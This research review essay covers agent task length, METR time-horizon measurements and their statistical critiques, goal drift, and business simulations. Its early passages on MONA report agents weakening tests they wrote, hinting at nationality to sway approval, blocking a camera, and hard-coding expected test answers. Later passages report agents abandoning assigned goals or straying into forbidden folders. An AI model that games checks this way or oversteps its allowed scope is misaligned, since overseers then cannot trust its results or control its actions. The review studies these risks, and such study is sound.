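The test-writing environment is especially relevant to closed tasks because an agent that writes its own tests can affect the check on its work. Ordinary training gave the agent an incentive to weaken that check, and MONA removed that incentive without anyone having to notice the cheating. But the two environments that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had only two steps each. They show that the timing of rewards can change what an agent learns to influence, and don't show that a thousand hours of work, each approved separately, would produce a successful project.

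The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each episode, and the episode's result served as the approval for the summary. The trained agent again learned to hint at nationality, this time to influence the frozen copy. In the library example, the librarian would wait to see how many visitors the letter brought in before scoring it.

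One drawback of MONA, according to Farquhar and colleagues, is that an agent trained with it would struggle to find a move like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and no overseer would have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they think monitoring is enough. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just prints the answers the tests expect, so each step has to be small enough for someone to check.

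In the camera environment, a simple grid, training the agent to optimise more steps ahead made it more likely to block the camera, but also helped when the overseer's estimates were poor. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the contrast between the two training methods in that environment and begins to test approval signals learned from data. Nobody overseeing a six-month project could supply perfect estimates, so MONA's usefulness will depend on how good such learned signals can be.

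### Whether errors become less consistent on longer tasks

If long tasks required a steady target, one might expect agents that work for longer to fail in a steady way too, by consistently pursuing the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this in research from the Anthropic Fellows Program. They ran models many times on the same task and divided the error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share due to variance:

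error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a coding task has ten tests and an agent fails two of them on average. If it always fails the same two, its error-incoherence is 0. If each test instead has a one-in-five chance of failing in any given run, the total error is still 0.2, but 0.16 of that is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.8.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general-knowledge and AI safety questions, and on repairs to real software. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors varied. Because longer runs might simply reflect harder tasks, they also compared runs on the same task. Runs with more actions than the median were markedly less consistent, although they scored about as well. They call the greater role of variance on long tasks their most robust finding, and suggest that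 future failures may look more like industrial accidents, such as an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent errors on the hardest. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critic writing as RobertM objects that a model's score on the measure is little evidence of how dangerous it is. RobertM's example is a highly capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as extremely incoherent even though it almost never made a mistake. A respondent from the paper's side conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for the subject of the study.

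Even the comparison within tasks has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers seem plausible than a short one, so the extra variation might come from the questions and not from the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes.

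This does not refute Soares, because error-incoherence describes only failures. An agent that got past nearly every obstacle would want its target in his sense even if its few failures were completely random. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually builds up over a long run unless something corrects it. Returning to the same target after each setback is one way to correct it.

The results are even weaker evidence about footprint. Every task used to measure error-incoherence had a fixed target, such as a correct answer or a set of unit tests, because bias can't be defined without one. An agent running a power plant would depend on the same pumps, operators and suppliers whether its mistakes were consistent or random.

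### Whether agents keep the goals they are given

Measuring goal drift tests persistence more directly. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language-model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then received news stories and emails that promoted the opposite goal but did not instruct them to switch. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

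All four models drifted to some extent. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instruction was simply to maximise profits. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, held its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

Arike and colleagues also told agents to pursue one goal temporarily as a means to the other. The longer this first phase lasted, the more the agents failed to switch back. The experiments suggest that this happens because agents increasingly copy the pattern of their own earlier actions as the record of those actions grows. The failures could matter more for footprint if agents instead came to pursue the temporary goal for its own sake, since an agent that kept raising money after its narrow project no longer needed it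 would have a much broader goal than it started with.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. When other models took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the trading experiments. Inheriting another agent's record had quite a different effect in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest, so the trading results may not carry over to other settings.

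Persistence determines how long an agent keeps acting on its footprint, but not how large the footprint is. The trading score depends on which stocks the agent holds, not on whether the fund makes money or emissions fall, so the task is close to closed despite its setting. Menon and colleagues provide good evidence that recent agents can hold a goal for longer, but almost none about whether they would try to influence a real market. That evidence has to come from agents whose results depend on customers and suppliers.

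Drift can also widen an agent's actual reach without enlarging its footprint. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents features to build and a constraint to respect. The agents broke some constraints much more readily than others, depending partly on the values at stake, outside pressure and how much context had accumulated. Arike and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to edit only certain files but gradually strays into forbidden folders.

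## Benchmark measurements of task length

The experiments on goal drift tested whether agents keep a goal, not how long a task they can finish. Most of the evidence about task length comes from METR's benchmark, which shows very fast growth. But METR built the benchmark mainly from closed tasks, so even a perfect measurement would not show whether agents' goals now depend on more of the world.

Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing to rate AI systems by how long humans need for the tasks the systems can complete, and cite similar ideas in work by Carlsmith and Cotra. New models soon get nearly full marks on an ordinary test, and nobody can say how 70% on one test compares with 40% on another. Human working time instead gives a single scale for comparing models released years apart.

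### How test results become a time horizon

The original collection has 170 tasks in three suites:

| Suite | Number of tasks | Task length | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a developer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine learning research engineering |

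METR added the very short tasks so that it could measure models from before 2023, which could do little else.

To find the task lengths, METR recorded more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the task length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time themselves. Failed attempts don't count towards the length, although people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

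Each agent then tries each task about eight times, and a program scores every run. On some tasks, a run either passes or fails. Other tasks produce a number, such as the speed of the agent's code, and METR counts the run as a success if the number reaches a human-level threshold. For RE-Bench, this threshold is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

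p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's predicted chance of success on a task of length t. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula is the same as

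p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Suppose the fit gives an agent h = 120 minutes and β = 0.8. Its 50% horizon is two hours. To find its 80% horizon, we set p = 0.8, which gives (t/120)^0.8 = 1/4, so t = 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.8), or about 21 minutes.

| Task length | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 21 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% |

This agent has a two-hour horizon, but it fails one time in five on tasks that take a person about 20 minutes. That gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. But Thomas Kwa explains in a January 2026 note for METR that the two figures are not independent measurements. Both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

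The curve also averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. Human working time is a useful guide to difficulty across the whole collection, but it poorly predicts whether an agent will complete a particular two-hour task.

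### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's time horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The longest horizon then doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR has since updated the tasks and the trend.

| Date | Doubling time | Longest time horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper | 207 days, measured from 2019 | 110 minutes (o3, added in April) | 170 |
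| January 2026 revision | 131 days, measured from 2023 | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 228 |
| May 2026 notice | No new figure | METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable | 228 |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months, or 110 days | About a work week (GPT-6 Astra) | Adds much longer and more open-ended tasks |

Part of the fall in doubling time from 207 to 131 days comes from starting the measurement in 2023 instead of 2019, since the doubling time from 2023 was already 165 days on the original tasks. The new tasks account for the rest, which METR attributes to a slightly different mix of difficulty. Measured from 2019, the doubling time hardly changed in the revision, at about 196 days. The fall therefore does not mean that progress sped up by that much after the paper came out.

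METR's January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. Long tasks are expensive to time because METR has to pay skilled people for days of work, and many of those people will fail. METR has measured times for most of the shorter tasks, so the most recent part of the trend depends most on estimates.

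The estimates soon became much less precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the leading horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR needs plenty of tasks that a model can't do to locate its 50% horizon, and it had few left for Opus 4.6. Cotra notes that the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not support any estimate above 16 hours.

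Kinniment and colleagues updated the collection in November. Newsroom America reports that they added open-ended work that calls for judgment and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about a work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. If a work week is 40 hours, that horizon is at the upper end of the range Cotra had thought likely for the end of the year.

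The original paper projected that horizons would pass one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If they start at 40 hours and double every 3.6 months, they would pass it in about seven and a half months, around the middle of 2027. This is simple extrapolation, and it applies only to the kinds of task METR measures.

To understand the early part of the trend, Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by GPT-4 and o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, but only 2 of o1's 32. Giving up too early accounted for 16 of o1's failures, compared with 8 of GPT-4's, though o1 was failing at harder tasks. o1 was better at getting around obstacles, as Soares would expect of an agent that can finish longer tasks. But the obstacles were technical problems, such as a broken installation, rather than people, such as a reluctant supplier.

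### What the collection leaves out

METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both people and agents. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes most of the ways a task could depend on the wider world, such as a customer changing her mind halfway through or a colleague being away when the agent needs an answer.

METR says that most jobs require people to interact with others and to meet standards that no algorithm can score, and that this is one reason an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. The original results include five tasks in which the agent has to write code that withstands an adversary, but these also have an automatic score.

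METR requires that a long task not split easily into parts, which excludes a thousand separate one-hour problems and favours work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. In such a task the agent has to keep track of more of its own work, which is easy to mistake for having to deal with more of the world. For example, an engineer who has spent two days on a fault may need to remember forty failed repairs, but all of them were to the same program.

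Kwa also notes that developers can use any task that a program can grade for reinforcement learning, and that they train their models extensively on such tasks. This makes it hard to build an automatically graded benchmark that doesn't overestimate performance in real work. Abilities may therefore be growing fastest on the tasks that depend least on other people, so a four-month doubling time in self-contained software work doesn't imply the same rate for running a shop.

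Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. He puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These differences don't match how much of the world each task depends on. Making coffee depends on very little beyond a kitchen, yet it is far harder for the model than two hours of programming.

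The meaning of a horizon of several months is therefore unclear. Kwa asks how much help from a manager a three-year horizon would assume, which can't be determined from METR's data. He adds that METR never defined very precisely which population of tasks its collection represents, so different reasonable ways of extending the collection could produce quite different trends.

If METR added ten month-long tasks, it could ask agents to translate large programs from one language into another, and the result would depend only on the files. Or it could choose typical month-long work, such as organising a conference, where speakers, venues and ticket buyers would all affect the result. In the second case, the longest tasks would depend on more of the world than the shorter ones, but only because METR had changed the kind of task along with the length. A trend line through both kinds could not show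 that length was responsible. The open-ended tasks added in November raise a mild version of this problem, even though METR's own staff judge some of the results.

Forecasts at that range are also very sensitive to the shape of the curve. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, in which case growth must eventually become faster than exponential. But there is little data on how much faster. In a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing this assumption alone moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

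### Statistical checks of the trend

Several people reanalysed METR's public data in 2026. Their results mostly concern how precisely the benchmark measures time horizons.

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they fitted

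log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

where α is the ability of the AI system and f converts human time into difficulty. In METR's version f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a 25-minute task in the collection is hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

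Nguyen and Fithian's model predicted results on tasks it had not seen better than a straight-line version did, on all 12 measures they used. The correction matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were in the flat region, and makes little difference for the strongest models. They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But they warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, the longest task in the data they studied, so going from a 20-hour horizon to a 40-hour one might be much easier, or much harder, than going from one hour to two.

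Nguyen and Fithian also list five conditions for a time horizon to measure what readers think it measures. They test only the last two: that human time predicts difficulty, and that equal jumps in the horizon mean the same thing wherever they occur. They assume the other three, including that the tasks represent the real work people care about. How much of the world an agent's goals depend on falls under that assumption. A better curve could give an exact horizon for self-contained programming without showing anything about work that depends on customers.

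Human working times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treats them as uncertain. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, that is evidence that it takes longer than six hours, but METR leaves the attempt out. Including failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects short and long tasks equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope.

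An error that increases with task length would change the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it was. Kwa reports a similar concern from a colleague, that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could make progress seem to have sped up more or less in 2025 than it did.

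Other analysts have asked whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works through a task. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that each agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, so its success rate has a half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed at half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord and others later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on, because agents succeeded at long tasks more often than a constant risk would predict.

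*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success rate against task length can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. For example, half the tasks of every length might be hard and half easy, with the agent's chance of success halving for every 10 minutes of length on hard tasks and every 100 minutes on easy ones. The risk is then constant within each task. But the overall success rate falls by 28% over the first 10 minutes of task length and by only 7% between 100 and 110 minutes, because almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks.

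Zhao gets around this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. In his model, the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the task's difficulty and s sets the time scale. The risk of failure rises during the task if k is above 1, stays constant if k is 1, and falls if k is below 1. The chance that two runs at length t both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t. The agent in the worked example succeeds at a one-hour task 64% of the time. Two runs would both succeed 50% of the time if k were 1, and 57% of the time if k were 2.

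The results show no sign of a falling risk. For all five leading models in the original data, runs started at different times point to a k above 1, assuming several things the data can't test. In the January 2026 data, this result depends on where the human times came from, and it disappears for every leading model if Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed with people. A k above 1 could mean that an agent's mistakes build up as it works, or that long tasks are harder for agents than expected from their human times. Telling these apart would require testing the same task at several lengths.

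Zhao also describes an analysis by Jonas Moss, who allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and found that this moved 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. That is a serious uncertainty for anyone deciding whether to trust an agent with a day's work, but none of these corrections changes what success depends on. If the eight-hour backtester job really took a person 18 hours, the result would still depend on the same code and speed test. Failure rates could matter indirectly. If agents tend to go wrong late in the work, people may check on long projects more often, and the checkers' decisions would then affect the result.

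### Computer-checked proofs

Some of the longest tasks that agents have finished are outside METR's collection, and their goals still depend on little of the world. According to Cotra, by early 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game to another system. Each job was very well specified and would take a person working alone many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people would have expected from the agents' time horizons.

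A long computer-checked proof is an even clearer case. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. People write these proofs slowly because they must spell out steps that a textbook would skip.

In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and the human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff finished the work in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. A month earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *Safely scaling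 multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

A proof checker's verdict depends on the proof, the definitions, the axioms, its own code and the computer that runs it. It doesn't depend on the argument's elegance, acceptance by a journal or the author's fame. Its main weakness is the statement of the theorem. If someone defined prime numbers wrongly, the checker could accept a flawless proof of the wrong result. Mathematicians therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but not the millions of lines that follow. An agent that could add a convenient definition or an extra axiom could cheat, much like an agent that could edit its own speed test.

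Such a proof would represent an enormous amount of human work, but it wouldn't give a time horizon in METR's sense unless someone had timed or estimated how long people take to do the same job. Agents working in parallel might also split much of the work.

Teamwork could also make an agent's success depend on what other agents did, unlike in METR's original tasks. An agent proving one part of the theorem would probably need results from agents working on other parts. The team's overall goal would still have a small footprint, because the checker would accept or reject the finished proof regardless of how the agents had interacted.

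The people directing the work may well have had broader aims, such as winning customers or impressing other mathematicians. The Riemann proof also has very wide effects, because mathematicians have published many results that assume the hypothesis, and those results no longer need the assumption. Lean would have accepted the proof even if none of those mathematicians had heard of it.

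## Comparisons of well-specified and open-ended tasks

A computer-checked proof can take a great deal of work and still depend on almost nothing outside the proof. In most projects that take people months, by contrast, the instructions are vague, colleagues change their minds, and people may disagree at the end about whether the project went well. The trend in task length would matter more for agents' goals if longer tasks were also more open-ended in these ways, and if agents could do them.

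The newsletter Understanding AI describes the tasks in METR's benchmark as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. People often call a task "open-ended" if it lacks any of these three properties, but only self-containment concerns how much of the world the task's goal depends on. For example, the quality of a translated poem is hard to grade but depends on little more than a page of text and whoever reads it. The result of an election depends on thousands of people, even though anyone can check it by counting the votes.

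### What the messiness factors measure

Kwa and colleagues knew their tasks were tidier than real work, so they scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. The table sorts some of these factors by whether they enlarge the footprint, a question METR wasn't asking.

| Factor | Does it add to what success depends on? |
|---|---|
| The agent has to coordinate or compete with others | Yes, because their choices affect the result and the agent could influence them |
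| The environment changes by itself | Only if the agent can influence the changes, as with a rival's prices but not the weather |
| The agent has to manage a limited resource | Only if someone can supply more, as a manager can with a budget |
| A program does not decide the whole score | Slightly, because the grader's opinion now matters |
| The agent has to go looking for information | Only if it has to ask people or persuade them to share it |
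| One mistake can ruin the attempt | No |
| The situation is novel | No |

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper.

A task's total messiness score doesn't show which factors it has. Recovering data from the only copy of a damaged disk might score three points for being novel, unforgiving and short of information. Running a street market stall might also score three, for rival traders, changing conditions and limited cash. The two tasks would get the same score, but only the stall's success depends on other people.

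Longer tasks in METR's collection tended to be messier. But few tasks in it involve other agents, scarce resources or changing environments, so the higher messiness scores must come largely from the other factors. For example, a long task may be more novel than a short one or leave more for the agent to find out. The longer tasks are therefore more open in the sense of being less tidy, but there is little sign that they depend on more of the world.

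### Lower success, similar growth

Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. In a sample of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information. But agents improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

Kwa and colleagues caution that they chose factors they expected to make real work harder for agents. These factors are not a neutral sample of the ways real tasks differ from benchmark tasks, so the lower scores partly confirm what the researchers already suspected.

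A simple extension of METR's curve shows how agents can do worse on messy tasks while improving just as fast:

p = σ(β(log h − log t) − γ(m − 3.2))

Here m is a task's messiness and γ is the penalty for each point above the average. Suppose, as an invented example, that β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2. Each extra point then cuts the agent's 50% time horizon by about 22%. An agent with a two-hour horizon on tasks of average messiness would have a 13-minute horizon, about a ninth as long, on tasks that score 12. If γ stays the same as models improve, both horizons double at the same rate. If they double every 3.6 months, agents would reach any given horizon on the messier tasks a little under a year after reaching it on the average ones.

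On this reading, messiness delays progress without stopping it. But no task in the collection scored above 8, so there is no evidence that γ stays constant for scores up to 12. There is also little evidence about the factors that involve other people, because they hardly appear in the collection.

The correlation between length and messiness also affects estimates of the time horizon. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) points out that its tasks differ in topic and messiness as well as length, so the mix of tasks at each length influences the estimates. If the longest tasks are also the messiest, some of the apparent effect of length is due to messiness. Adding long but tidy tasks could then raise the measured horizons without any change in the models.

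### What reviewers reject

According to METR, agents also perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. In 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found none of the work ready to merge as it stood. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code.

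The side experiment on METR's own code gave a less clear result. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from an internal project and split one in two, making six. Maintainers gave a fix 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if they had only trivial complaints, and 1 if they could merge it as it was. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 on one issue, 0.85 on a second, and 0 on the remaining four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1 on one issue, 0.45 on a second, and 0 on the remaining four.

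These results were consistent with METR's usual curves when task length was measured by the time an outside contractor needed. The agents did worse than the curves would predict if task length was measured by the maintainers' own times, which were 5 to 18 times shorter. Six tasks are too few to rule out a large penalty for human grading, but the experiment suggests that some of the difficulty of real work comes from not knowing the project.

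In the 18 open-source tasks, the reviewers objected only to problems inside the software project. The model could have fixed the documentation, for example, without dealing with any users. Human grading does make success depend on the reviewer's opinion, so an agent might try to make its work look better than it is. But making the software popular would depend on thousands of users, competing products and perhaps a well-timed recommendation. The drop from 38% success on the tests to zero under human review shows how much the tests missed, but it is little evidence of whether the model could handle those outside factors.

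### Cheap checks as an explanation

A popular explanation for agents' uneven abilities is that they do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. In 2026, a researcher with access to METR's tasks tested this and several similar explanations. The researcher had GPT-5.4 explore each HCAST and RE-Bench environment and score the task on about 25 features. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent could check its exact score any number of times, whether it could recover from mistakes, and whether the task needed a novel idea.

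The analysis then compared these features with how hard each task was for AI, beyond what its length would predict:

residual = actual success rate − success rate predicted from task length

Suppose a model's curve predicts 50% success on two-hour tasks, and the model completes one of them 80% of the time. The residual is +0.3, so that task is easier for the model than its length suggests. The analysis averaged the residuals of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

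The three explanations that the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects, and one effect ran opposite to the expected direction. Among the wider set of features, only one reached statistical significance, and only barely, on one of three measures. That feature was whether an agent could succeed by combining approaches it already knew.

The researcher still thinks agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, and blames the null result mainly on the method and the data. Every task in the collection is scored automatically, and most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Because the tasks differ so little in how checkable they are, comparing them reveals little about whether checkable tasks are easier. GPT-5.4's scores may also have been unreliable, because some of the features had vague definitions.

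Even a strong result would have been mostly about how tasks are graded. Nearly all the features concern feedback, originality or the structure of the work, and none measures how many other people can affect the outcome. The closest is whether success is clearly due to the agent's own skill or partly outside its control. But a task could be partly outside the agent's control because of a random number generator, rather than because of people whose opinions the agent could change.

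Comparisons between kinds of work are also limited, because the gap between programming and using a computer by sight comes partly from agents' poor perception. Even within software, the measured rate of progress varies. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of automatically checked problems from large open-source projects, compared with 143 days on their own tasks. They suspect part of the difference comes from the time estimates for SWE-bench, which may understate how long contractors need for the easiest problems.

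SWE-Lancer looks closer to a real market, because its tasks are about 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork that paid over $1 million in total. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although one would expect better-paid jobs to take longer and so be harder for agents. METR's January note says the reason is still unclear. Although the prices are real, an agent taking the test doesn't have to win the contract, negotiate the fee or keep the client happy.

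### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for judgment and bear on whether AI could automate AI research. In one, the evaluation-design task, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful for their own research. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and their performance was measured against that of humans.

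Newsroom America reports that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But on evaluation design, Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That grade is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being ready to use. Faisal treats the newest designs as promising but not yet usable.

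The evidence is thin, because there are few judgment tasks and METR estimated most of the human times in the new collection. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

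Neither task tests how well an agent deals with the outside world. The philosophical task probably uses Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings that is one of five tasks in an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 by METR (2026). Once people have rated the arguments, a program can compare a model's scores with theirs in seconds, and nothing the model writes can change their ratings. The task may require excellent judgment, but its goal depends on as little of the world as adding numbers does.

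Success at designing an evaluation depends on a little more of the world, because the staff's opinions decide the result and a persuasive description might sway them. Still, an agent could fail simply by proposing a dull or flawed experiment. That would be evidence that coding skill doesn't fully carry over to research judgment. The agent could be better or worse at winning customers or working with colleagues than at research.

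### Assignments from real employers

Some AI companies have begun comparing how their models perform on benchmarks with how they perform on work assigned by their own staff. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on this work than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original collection. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is enormous. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google to compare the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. By Faisal's account, these are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data for the same models are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

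Naam's comparison estimates the longer figures from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It converts those scores into equivalent METR horizons instead of running the models on METR's tasks. He acknowledges the objections that this index may not be the ideal measure and that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible.

Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% success and the slope of 0.8 used in the earlier worked example has an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, the agent has to succeed at about 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to under four minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is.

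Familiarity with the work could matter too. If a company measures task length by how long its own experienced staff would need, it will get much shorter times than METR gets from outside contractors. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff. Neither familiarity nor the impossible tasks would mean that the assignments depended on more of the world.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. This seems to conflict with the 2025 paper, in which growth was similar on messier and tidier tasks. But METR scored all its tasks automatically at that time, and even the messiest were fairly tidy. Employees may also give models harder assignments as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

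Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own work, including the two that lead its capabilities index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is good evidence that high benchmark scores don't yet make a model a satisfactory colleague. But an employer can reject a report because it is badly argued, without waiting to see whether anyone reads it.

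Researchers could test how much harder a task becomes when it depends on other people by keeping the work the same and changing only who can affect the result. For example, an agent might draw up a month's rota for a café from a fixed list of when each person is free, then do the job again with twelve real employees who can refuse a shift, swap with a friend or ignore its messages. Both versions would be easy to grade by checking whether someone is working each shift. If agents did much worse with the real employees, poor grading couldn't explain the difference.

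## Agents judged on business results in simulations and real shops

An agent that runs a business depends on other people in more ways than an agent that draws up a rota. Suppliers set its costs, customers decide whether to buy, and rivals can undercut it. Since 2025, researchers have put agents in charge of simulated and real businesses and judged them mainly by the money they made. These studies come closest to testing whether an agent judged by results tries to influence more of the world.

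### A simulated year with one vending machine

The best-known test began with Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. They wanted to know whether an agent could keep a long job on track, so they made every step simple. The agents' performance still often deteriorated over long runs.

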